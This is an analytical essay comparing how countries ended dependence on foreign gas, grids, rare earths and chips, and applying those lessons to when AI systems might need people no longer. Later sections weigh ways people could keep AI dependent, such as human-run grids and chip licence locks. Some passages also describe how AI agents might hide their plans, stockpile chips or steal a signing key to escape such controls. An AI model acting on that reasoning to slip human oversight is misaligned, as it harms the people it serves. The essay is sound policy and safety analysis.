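The EU has found the rest of its Russian gas harder to give up. ACER's *Russian gas import contracts and diversification* (2026), a report from the EU's energy regulators, found that Russian gas still met about 12% of EU demand. In the first five months of 2026, pipeline imports from Russia were 7% higher than a year earlier, and imports of Russian liquefied gas were 11% higher. Long-term contracts were still in force, some buyers were taking extra deliveries before a full ban in November 2027, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had made other supplies scarcer.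 By November, the EU had spent €8.7 billion on liquefied gas from the Russian Arctic, according to Euronews' *EU's Russian LNG bill hits €8.7 billion as import ban looms* (2026).

The exact cost of the switch is unknown. The price of gas rose from about €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021 to a peak of more than €300 in August 2022. EU governments set aside more than €500 billion to protect households and firms from high energy prices, according to the think tank Bruegel. But prices had begun to rise before the invasion, and much of this money was a transfer from taxpayers to consumers.

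The Baltic states' exit from the Russian-run electricity grid was much smoother. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had stopped buying Russian electricity in 2022 but still relied on that grid to keep the frequency of their current steady. They disconnected on 8 February 2025, ran on their own overnight and joined the continental European grid the next day. bb.lv's *How the Baltic States Survived the First Year After Disconnecting from BRELL* (2026) describes the year that followed as almost unnoticed.

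The Baltic states switched electricity grids in two days, but the preparation took much longer. Leaving the Russian grid had been a strategic aim since 2007, according to the Government of Lithuania, and the three countries settled on a plan in 2018. The Estonian Competition Authority's *Synchronisation of the Baltic States' electricity system with continental Europe* puts the cost at about €1.6 billion, including Poland's share, while Grigorjana (2025), in *Baltic States Synchronise with Europe*, puts it at more than €2 billion. The EU paid about three-quarters, according to PISM's *Baltic States Synchronise Electricity Grids with the EU*. The Baltic states now rely on their European neighbours instead of Russia, and damage to cables under the Baltic Sea is a new worry.

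### Why Japan still needs Chinese rare earths

Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, electric motors and many electronic devices. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near disputed islands, and Japanese importers soon reported that rare earth shipments from China had stopped. At the time, China supplied about 90% of Japan's rare earth imports.

An official at Japan's trade ministry put together a package of just over $1 billion to reduce this dependence, according to the Khaleej Times. The strategy included rescuing Lynas, an Australian mining company in financial trouble, Quartz reports. China's share fell to about 60% over the next decade, and in 2023 the World Economic Forum published an article called *How Japan solved its rare earth minerals dependency issue*.

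That title was premature. When relations worsened again, Jiji Press' *Japan Struggling to Reduce Rare Earth Dependence on China* (2026) quoted people familiar with the matter who said reducing the dependence was "not an easy task". *Japan leans more on China for rare earths despite lower imports* reported that Vietnam, the second-largest supplier, shipped only about 221 tons in January 2026. In March, Lynas agreed to reserve for Japan 75% of its output of heavy rare earth oxides, the scarcer kind, Caixin Global (2026) reported.

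Rare-earth ore is not especially rare, but its metals are hard to separate because they are chemically very alike. Separating them can take hundreds of steps, and China has most of the plants and experience. The Lowy Institute argues that diversification is incomplete until other countries can do this processing too.

### Chips in China, machines in Russia

China adopted a national plan for its chip industry in 2014, when factories in the country, including foreign-owned ones, made about 15% of the chips it used. Three state funds have since raised about 690 billion yuan (roughly $95 billion). The third raised half of that in 2024, according to The Standard. Local governments and companies have spent much more.

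Chinese companies supplied 33% of the country's chips in 2024, according to Nikkei figures in TrendForce (2026). The government had earlier set a target of 70% by 2025, and industry executives have now proposed 80% by 2030. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* that the share of Chinese equipment in Chinese chip factories rose by 10 percentage points in 2025, to 35%, and passed 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, two of the main steps in making chips.

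The hardest step is lithography, which prints the patterns on a chip. According to Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026), this bottleneck is unlikely to clear soon. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. The team included former engineers from the Dutch company ASML, so part of China's progress came from hiring people who already had the know-how.

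Russia began its own drive to replace imports after Western countries imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014. It did well with food. By about 2020 it exported more pork than it imported, although it still bought most of its sugar beet seed from abroad.

Russia has done badly at replacing imported technology. *Revisiting Russian war-time import substitution* (Simola, 2026) finds that heavy investment has brought little progress, and that dependence on imports has increased in many industries. In *Исключение электроники* (2026), Tseiko reports that 52% of Russian companies surveyed had found no replacement for their foreign equipment. In July 2026 the government cut its 2030 target for Russian-made electronics in public administration from 80% to 58.7%, according to CNews' *Госсектору добавят иностранного «железа»* (2026).

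Russian companies have mostly changed suppliers. Simola (2024) found in *Recent trends in Russia's import substitution of technology products* that they had replaced many sanctioned goods with similar ones from other countries. But Korhonen and Simola (2025) found in *From sanctions to price surges* that prices of sanctioned goods had risen, often drastically. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, which has an interest in making Russia look weak, says China now supplies about 90% of Russia's microchips.

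### The cases compared

The shares in this table measure different things, so they are only a rough guide.

| Case | Dependence at the start | Trigger | Time taken | Cost | What remained | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rubber | 97% of supply | Japanese conquests, 1942 | 2 to 3 years | About $2.2 billion | Some natural rubber in most products | Making butadiene |
| German oil | About 70% imported in 1938 | Preparation for war, from 1933 | About 10 years, after 20 of research | No reliable total; needed price guarantees | About half of needs | Building and defending the plants |
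| Japanese rare earths | About 90% from China | Halted shipments, 2010 | Unfinished after 16 years | Over $1 billion at first | 60% or more from China | Processing |
| EU gas | 45% of imports from Russia | Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | About 3 years for most of it | Uncertain; over €500 billion in aid | About 12% of demand | Long contracts and scarce alternatives |
| Baltic grid | All frequency control | Fear of Russian pressure, 2007 | 18 years, including 7 after the final plan | €1.6 to 2 billion | None on Russia | New lines and a stable frequency |
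| Chinese chips | About 85% made abroad in 2014 | National plan, 2014; US controls, 2022 | Unfinished after 12 years | Over $95 billion | 67% from foreign companies in 2024 | Lithography |
| Russian technology | High, but varies by industry | Sanctions, 2014 | Unfinished after 12 years | No reliable total; dearer imports | Higher than before in many industries | Machinery and electronics |

None of these countries became fully self-sufficient. The Baltic states came closest to a clean break, and they did it by joining another grid.

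The cases broadly suggest that a country can replace a commodity or a connection within years, but that replacing a deep supply chain that relies on workers' unwritten know-how takes decades. Rare earths are the main exception. They are raw materials, but Japan has had almost as much trouble with them as China has had with chips. The difficulty seems to depend on whether anyone else already knows how to supply the product. Norway and the United States already exported gas, but few companies outside China could separate heavy rare earths.

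How long a switch took also depends on whether the earlier research is counted. American companies could build rubber plants in two years partly because German chemists had already invented the type of rubber the plants made. Germany built its fuel plants in about a decade, but the first research on them began more than twenty years before the Nazi government's price guarantee.

Urgency also explains some of the differences. The United States treated rubber as a matter of survival, while Japan could accept remaining 60% dependent on China as long as China kept selling. The remaining dependence may therefore reflect how much independence a country was willing to pay for, as well as how much it could achieve.

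### Using dependence as a weapon

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade gives a country power over a partner that would suffer from losing the trade and struggle to replace it. Nazi Germany had this power in south-eastern Europe. In 1938 it bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but Bulgaria supplied less than 2% of Germany's imports, so ending the trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more.

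The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended this idea to networks in a 2019 article on "weaponised interdependence". Many networks run through a few hubs, and a government with legal power over a hub can spy on the traffic or shut others out. In 2012, SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, cut off many Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. ASML is a similar hub in the chip industry, which is why the United States pressed the Dutch government to restrict ASML's sales to China.

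This power can be temporary. Suppose a cut-off costs the buyer 10 a month until it finds a replacement, and costs the seller 2 a month permanently because the buyer never comes back. At a discount rate of 0.5% a month, the seller's loss is worth 400 today. The buyer's loss is worth about 330 if it needs three years to find a replacement, so the seller comes off worse, but about 520 if it needs five. Russia's state gas company, Gazprom, was a seller that came off worse. In 2023, after losing most of its European sales, it reported its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

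People would have leverage over AI agents through both electricity and new chips. Cutting off electricity would hurt the agents almost at once, but countries have replaced similar supplies within years. A cutoff of new chips would take years to hurt them, though they might also need much longer to replace chips than electricity.

### Did US export controls speed up China's chip industry?

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* accepts that the controls disrupted Chinese access to the best chips and machines, but argues that their main effect was to speed up the adoption of Chinese equipment.

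There is a plausible reason for this. A chip factory loses a lot of money when a machine spoils its wafers, so Chinese factories used to prefer proven foreign machines. As a result, Chinese equipment makers had few customers and few chances to find and fix faults in their machines. Once factories could no longer count on foreign machines, they had a reason to put up with worse Chinese ones while those improved.

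Another CSIS report, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, disputes this. It notes that China was pursuing self-sufficiency and investing in its equipment makers years before the controls, and finds that China made the most progress in parts of the industry that faced no controls, where companies could still buy whatever they needed from abroad.

That comparison has a weakness, because the United States chose to restrict the most difficult technologies, where China would have progressed slowly anyway. The timing of the rise in Chinese equipment is not conclusive either, because China's own policy also changed. Officials now usually reject a new chip factory unless at least half its equipment is Chinese, according to Reuters reporting in SiliconANGLE (2025). They make exceptions for the most advanced production lines, because no suitable Chinese machines exist.

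Both reports could be right about different things. The controls probably sped up the use of Chinese machines for ordinary chips and delayed China's production of the most advanced ones. A factory can buy a Chinese etching machine this year, but it can't buy a Chinese substitute for ASML's best machine. If so, an embargo gains the most time where the embargoed country lacks the most know-how, although that country also learns from the embargo what to work on.

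People who wanted to keep AI agents dependent would face the same choice. Withholding ordinary supplies, such as power equipment or repair work, would give the agents a reason to develop substitutes, and they could soon make them. Withholding the most advanced chipmaking equipment might delay them for much longer. But people would have to agree to withhold it, and China's experience shows how much a determined buyer will spend to get around such restrictions.

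### What would be different for AI agents?

These countries all started with much that AI agents lack. The United States built its rubber plants with existing oil companies, construction workers, power stations and courts, so it had to add only one new industry. AI agents would have to replace the people doing all of that work before they could do without humans. In that respect, the national cases make independence look easier than it would be for AI.

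Most of the countries also ended their dependence by turning to other people. AI agents that one government had cut off could do the same if another country was willing to supply them. They would no longer need that particular government, but they would still depend on humans. This might slow their move to independence, since they would have less need to make things for themselves.

AI agents would have a large advantage over countries in spreading know-how. China has had to train chip engineers one at a time and hire others from abroad. If one AI system learned to adjust a lithography machine, its developers or the system itself could give that skill to every copy within hours. AI agents might therefore outpace countries most in building deep supply chains, which have delayed countries the longest.

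The first copy would still have to learn the skill, and some steps would take time however many copies there were. A factory has to order machines, install them and run test batches, and each batch of advanced chips takes about three months to make. A million copies of an expert could plan better tests and run more of them at once, but they couldn't make a single batch finish much sooner. Congress faced the same kind of limit with guayule, which it couldn't make grow faster.

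AI agents might also find it easier than countries do to reduce what they use. A country can ration tyres and petrol, but it still has to feed its people. An AI population could pause most of its copies if whoever controlled it was willing to get less done. It might then need to replace only a small part of today's chip industry.

Governments usually announced their plans to end a dependence. The Baltic states gave Russia seven months' notice, and China published its targets. AI agents might want to hide their plans, which would probably slow the agents down.

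## How long might it take before AI systems can do without people?

Countries that stopped depending on foreign suppliers still had their own workers, but AI systems could do without people only if machines took over all the essential work, from mining quartz to restarting a power grid. Ajeya Cotra thinks this will probably happen within ten years, while Timothy B. Lee thinks fifty years is a better guess.

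In a January 2026 post, Cotra calls AI systems self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after everyone had died. They could first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. Eventually they would need new chips, buildings and power stations, and then new science to get round shortages of materials.

AI systems might know how to run every power station with robots, but they would still depend on people while people did the work and few robots existed. Cotra doubts that the delay between knowing how to automate the work and doing so would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers would race to automate.

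An AI that only wanted to keep a few copies of itself running on solar power and salvaged chips could fail this test and still outlive humanity by decades. People could stop being essential to such an AI well before the date Cotra is trying to forecast. Cotra also expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the last human workers are.

### Ten years or fifty?

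Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. In their debate in Asterisk, Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen.

Most of the gap between their forecasts is about robots rather than software. Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years, but that it would have too few robot bodies to operate.

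Lee's caution comes from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no hardware breakthrough. Waymo's driverless taxis also work well, but Lee expects them to take years more to replace most ordinary taxis. Once someone has built a robot with all the abilities of a human body, he thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion of them.

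### Hands or control?

Lee thinks robots' bodies fall well short of human bodies, especially in the hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra thinks the bigger problem is control, as it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots far more useful.

Remote control helps separate the problem of building a robot's body from the problem of controlling it, because if a person can do a job through a robot, the robot's body is good enough for that job. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that surgeons have operated through machines. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which is just two rigid fingers with no sense of touch.

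A trial by the robot company Figure also favours Cotra. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of household trials, such as making beds and folding towels, in 30 homes that were new to them. They completed only 9% when Figure left its large dataset of human behaviour out of the training and kept the other conditions the same, so most of their success came from better training.

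Robot hands are also improving. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes palm cameras and fingertip touch sensors as new hardware. The touch sensors can detect a force of about three grams, according to The Decoder. In demonstrations, the robot has picked out a single pill and dispensed liquid from a syringe, though demonstrations don't show how often a robot fails.

The repairs that data centres need still look difficult for robots. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reported in February that no robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a PC case, where space is tight and visibility is poor. Robots did better with ports they could reach easily. In one experiment, a robot inserted four types of connector without a failure, but took 27 seconds each time.

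Lee concedes that hands might matter less if robots were cheap and reliable, because people could then redesign machines to have bigger knobs. Binder goes further and suggests mounting tools directly on robot arms, since a robot doesn't need to grip a drill and pull its trigger.

### How long a robot lasts

Lee worries at least as much about durability. He describes a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Factory trials suggest he is right to worry. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) lists heat and wear on parts among the problems of running robots continuously. A reporter for Tide News (潮新闻), in *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), found that the humanoids at one car factory had all gone back to the laboratory for adjustments.

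If factories make 100 million robots a year and each lasts five years, 500 million will eventually be at work. If each lasts a week and nobody can repair it, fewer than 2 million will be working at any time. Robots that could repair each other would change this calculation, because a worn-out elbow motor would put a robot out of work for a few hours instead of permanently.

### The last 1% of the work

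For most jobs, Lee expects a specialised robot to be cheaper and tougher than a humanoid. A company might bolt a robot arm to the floor, automate 95 to 99% of a job, and hire someone to carry the parts and fix breakdowns. It would then expand by adding both robots and workers. Ben Armstrong of MIT takes a similar view of car factories, calling humanoids a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

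Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the odd jobs. Programmers automated chess and arithmetic one at a time, but AI companies automated coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time by training models on a very broad range of text. She thinks physical work will follow the second pattern.

Binder answers Lee differently. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. By then, Binder thinks, someone would probably have automated the last tasks too. This is a good reply to the claim that a few awkward tasks would stop rapid growth, though the freed workers would have to live near the remaining work and know how to do it. But an economy that had grown 20-fold and still needed people for one task in 20 would be no more self-sufficient than before, because it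 would stop if those people died.

### Know-how in chip factories

Lee and Cotra also disagree about whether anyone will bother to automate the most specialised work. Lee asks whether a chip factory would run much faster without people, because if not, its owner would save only some salaries. Cotra replies that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, so the profit would come from building more factories. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, adds that the United States lacks trained people to staff new ones.

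Lee suspects that the real shortage is of expertise that is hard to write down, which a robot body would not fix. An AI that had learned the expertise would fix it, and the shortage makes teaching an AI worthwhile. Some of this knowledge may be easier to capture than it sounds. Tide News gives the example of experienced chemical plant workers who know what a certain level of vibration or noise means. Sensors can record the vibration and noise, along with what went wrong afterwards. Knowledge that leaves no such record would be harder for an AI to learn.

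### Routes that bypass robots

AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine very intelligent systems directing laboratory research that leads to tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. He points out that aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, yet nobody is close to building an artificial bird that uses as little energy and can land on a branch.

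Neither of them has much evidence on this, and Cotra says only that she finds it hard to put a very low upper limit on the probability. If it did happen, people could not foresee it from figures on robot production.

### What would change their minds?

Lee would watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they can do and, above all, how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid increase in their number, even if they were mediocre, would be a sign that he was wrong. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would expect people to keep an essential role.

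Cotra would plot improvements in robot hands and in production. She would expect general-purpose robots to get noticeably better within a couple of years, and if they stagnated, she would push back her forecast for this route. But she would also include specialised machines in the map of the production chain that she wants someone to make.

Lee's warning sign has partly appeared. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. At least 16,000 more shipped in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台* (2026). Other counts for the first half range from about 19,100 worldwide to more than 40,000 from China alone. The lower figure is from TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), and the higher is from a Chinese industry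 body, as reported in Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). The sources may define a humanoid differently.

Few of these robots do work that AI systems depend on. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 in six months. Salvador reports that companies install more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots a year and that five million are already at work. So far, robot use looks closer to the world of specialised machines that Lee describes.

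Factory robots' performance is uneven. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. A BMW manager said in August that humanoids were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops. Aitu, a Chinese company, says its sewing-factory robots separate pieces of one kind of fabric correctly 97% of the time, but its chief executive told Tide News that they work at only 20 to 30% of human efficiency. Xinhua reports that a robot on a seat-belt line took as little as 12.9 seconds to do a task that had taken a worker about 18.

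Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people at the tasks they reviewed. They regard speed as a smaller problem than transfer, the ability to cope with objects and places that a robot hasn't trained on. Figure's 56% success rate is real progress on transfer, but the same rate on repairs would be too low to keep a data centre running.

### From ten thousand robots to a hundred million

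Cotra asks Lee whether they should simply extrapolate once production of a good enough robot is doubling every year. Going from 10,000 robots a year to 100 million is a 10,000-fold increase, which takes about 13.3 doublings. The table shows how long this would take, and how long it would take starting from 50,000 a year, which is roughly what Counterpoint Research expects for 2026.

| Time for production to double | From 10,000 a year | From 50,000 a year |
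|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.6 years | 5.5 years |
| 1 year | 13.3 years | 11.0 years |
| 18 months | 19.9 years | 16.4 years |
| 2 years | 26.6 years | 21.9 years |

The date of self-sufficiency depends much more on how fast robot production grows than on its starting level. Nobody knows how many robots a year self-sufficiency would require, but a tenfold change in that number adds or removes only about 3.3 doublings. At one doubling a year, needing a billion robots a year instead of 100 million would delay the date by a little over three years.

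Production of humanoid robots doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). At that pace, manufacturers would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière warn against relying on this projection, because the trend started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Market analysts at IDC (2026) forecast just over 510,000 shipments in 2030. Reaching that number from 50,000 in 2026 would mean doubling every 14 or 15 months, and at that pace production would reach 100 million a year in about 2040.

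The first physical limit would probably be reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's factories make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if nobody else buys any. At the recent pace, robot makers would reach that limit in mid-2028, though suppliers are expanding. Building a new robot factory also takes at least 6 to 9 months in China, and usually two years or more in the West.

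Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030 would then be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. These figures assume that people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that help to build more robots.

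### The industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides the growth of an AI-run economy into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, and output might grow tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and automated factories build more factories and robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that such a system could double about once a year with existing technology, and faster as the technology improved. In the third stage, microscopic machines might copy themselves within weeks or even days.

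The estimate for the third stage draws on biology, where small organisms can multiply very fast. A LessWrong reader objected that evolution need not have found the fastest possible design, so biology gives only a lower bound on how fast machines could multiply. But organisms copy themselves from whatever is around them, and nobody has built a machine that comes close to doing this. David Manheim questioned the estimate for the first stage, arguing that if the best workers are many times better than average, Davidson and Hadshar may have greatly underestimated what AI direction could add.

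Binder reaches a similar figure for the second stage using the American government's input-output tables for 2017. These record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Assuming that robots and chips replaced all the workers, Binder finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

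Machines can make more machines, but not the workers needed to run them. Suppose machines worth 100 produce new machines worth 70 a year, after replacing those that wear out. Today much of that new equipment would stand idle for lack of staff. If robots could staff it as soon as it was ready, the stock of machines would double in about a year. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

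Growth would be slower at first. In Binder's model, the whole economy's output takes several years to double and electricity generation takes about four, though robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

This is much faster than the 10 to 20 years that Lee allows between a working prototype and robots everywhere. But input-output tables record what a factory buys and omit what its staff know. Binder also assumes that AI can already do all human work, and says nobody knows whether that will happen in 2030 or 2050. His calculation therefore weakens Lee's argument about scaling but doesn't address the doubts about hands, durability and know-how.

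### How much of itself can a factory make?

Closure is the engineering term for the share of its own parts that a production system can make. The idea was important in a 1980 NASA study of a factory on the Moon, in which engineers imagined landing a 100-ton "seed" that would build a copy of itself from lunar soil in about a year. The number of factories would then double each year. The engineers recognised that the factory might have to import some parts from Earth, especially electronics.

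Later work has run into the same obstacle. RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer began developing in 2005, could make about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts, but people had to supply the motors and chips. In a newsletter on AI, Clark describes a more recent plan for lunar industry that would take six generations of equipment. The first would make things like gases, crude alloys and solar cells, and only the last would make all of its own electronics.

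Closure explains why dependence could persist through very fast growth and then end suddenly. If c is the closure of a robot industry, and people supply enough outside parts each year for X whole robots, the industry can build

X/(1 - c)

robots a year. With X at 10,000, it can build 100,000 a year at 90% closure and a million at 99%. At 100% the limit disappears, and so does the need for human suppliers.

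High closure would also make stockpiling easier. A warehouse of outside parts would last ten times as long at 99% closure as at 90%, for the same rate of production. If the missing parts were chips, AI systems could store enough to keep building robots for years. They might then be independent in practice long before they could make everything themselves.

### Could people keep AI dependent on purpose?

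Some proposals aim to preserve AI's dependence on people. Governments could keep people in charge of power grids, control who makes AI chips and where they go, or require data centres that can't run without human staff. The reasoning resembles nuclear deterrence, since an AI that destroyed humanity would destroy itself too, though nobody would have to decide to retaliate.

Chips could also contain a lock. In 2024 researchers at the RAND Corporation examined chips that would stop working unless their owner regularly renewed a licence. Such a chip would make an AI depend on whoever issued the licences. But the AI could end that dependence with a single theft, by stealing the digital key used to sign the licences, so a lock is a weaker tie than human skill.

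Keeping AI systems dependent on people is in one respect easier than making them self-sufficient. Self-sufficiency requires machines to do every essential job, so people could preserve the dependence by keeping just one that AI systems can't find a way around, without banning robots from every factory and mine.

The main objection is that companies profit from automating each job that remains. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Even at a tenth of human speed, it would take 60 weeks, not counting repairs and supervision. Carscoops reports that General Motors grades its suppliers on how many workers they replace with robots. Xinhua reports that owners of Chinese clothing factories can't recruit enough people.

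This pressure would grow as fewer human jobs remained. If people had chosen to protect one job in a factory and every other step was automated, a strike or a shortage of skilled workers in that job would leave the rest of the factory idle. That would make the protected job the most valuable one to automate, and the owner would have reason to spend far more on automating it than the workers' wages alone would justify.

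Competition between states makes a ban even harder. Binder argues that if one country forbade a fully automated economy, another could build one and become much richer and better armed. In an economy that doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean four times the production. China already supports humanoid robots in its current five-year plan, according to Fortune (2026), and has a programme to build the capacity to deploy 10,000 by the end of 2026. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in industrial growth even if they lost the race to build the most capable AI.

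Suppose ten countries could each build a self-sufficient AI economy, and each had a 90% chance of keeping a ban on doing so for the next decade. If they decided independently, the chance that all ten would keep it is about 35%. In reality each would watch the others, so one violation could set off several more, but good inspections could make every country more willing to comply.

People have protected human jobs before. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, and in 2025 American dockworkers won a six-year contract that rules out fully automated terminals. Petrol stations and ports can't easily move abroad, but a chip factory can be built in another country. A closer precedent is the agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise takes little money to keep, whereas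 keeping people in the chip industry could mean giving up a great deal of growth.

A narrow rule would probably have the best chance. Governments might agree, for instance, that only people may install and repair the machines that print the most advanced chips, since very few companies do this work. The rule would fail if AI systems could manage with cruder chips. It would also require those companies not to train AI on what their engineers know, even though such an AI could help them make more chips that are in high demand.
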